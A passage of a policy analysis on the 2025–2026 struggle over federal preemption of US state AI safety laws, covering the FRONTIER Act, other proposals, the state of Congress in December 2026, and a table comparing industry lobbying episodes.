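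There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. When a developer changes how it trains a model to comply with California law, the model changes for everyone, so Californians in effect decide for people in other states, who never voted on the matter. The same was true of car emissions, where Congress chose to let California go first. Congress can decide differently for AI, but it would have to write its own rule to give the rest of the country a real say.

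The counterargument is that companies have weakened their position by waiting. When the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, no state had enacted a safety law for frontier models. About a year later three states had, the last of which requires audits, and the Massachusetts Senate then voted for a stricter one. On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for state-set baseline safety standards, which would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

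Some members of Congress have also begun to ask for more in exchange for preemption. In 2025 the industry's allies proposed ten years without state rules and offered nothing in return. A year later the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted audits, fines of $1 million a day and a power to stop a model, in exchange for preemption in only three areas.

Delay is only part of the explanation. The hacking incidents of 2026 would have made legislators stricter even without it, and pressure from companies weakened some state laws, including New York's. Colorado replaced its discrimination law with a milder one. Congress might not have accepted a moderate bargain in 2025, because many Democrats and Republican governors opposed any preemption. Still, the companies that backed the moratorium made their largest demand when they had the most support in Washington, and spent a year on a proposal that lost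 99–1.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Bills that do not pass by January 3, 2027 die with the current Congress, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control. House Democrats have been the main opponents of broad preemption, so a federal law that blocks stricter state laws without imposing strong duties of its own now has little chance. A strict federal minimum that states could exceed would still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Until one side compromises, state laws remain in force, and the Justice Department can challenge them only one at a time.

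| Episode | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium and defense bill, 2025 | Lobbying | Nothing | Neither attempt became law | No, the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them |
| The executive order and Task Force, since December 2025 | Nothing | Federal help in court and pressure on states | In force, but a new president can revoke it | No |
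| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act, 2026 | They would accept audits, incident reports and, in the later bill, emergency orders | They would get one national standard | Not enacted, and the FRONTIER Act dies in January unless it passes | Not yet, but an outsider could check most of the duties |
| Senate draft, 2026 | They would accept a duty of care and a power to block models | They would get preemption of uncertain breadth | No published text by mid-September | Not yet, and the effect would depend on who ran the tests |
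| SAFE AI Act outline, 2026 | They would accept similar duties | They would get no ceiling | Not yet a bill | Not yet, but states could add stricter rules |
| AI campaign spending, 2025 to 2026 | At least $125 million raised by Leading the Future alone | The defeat of Bores, but losses for most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed | It will face a less friendly Congress | No |
| Cryptocurrency suits and the GENIUS Act, 2023 to 2025 | Legal fees and more than $130 million in campaign spending | Bitcoin funds, an end to the Coinbase case and a federal statute | Yes so far, though no new administration has tested it | Somewhat, through reserves that protect people who hold stablecoins |
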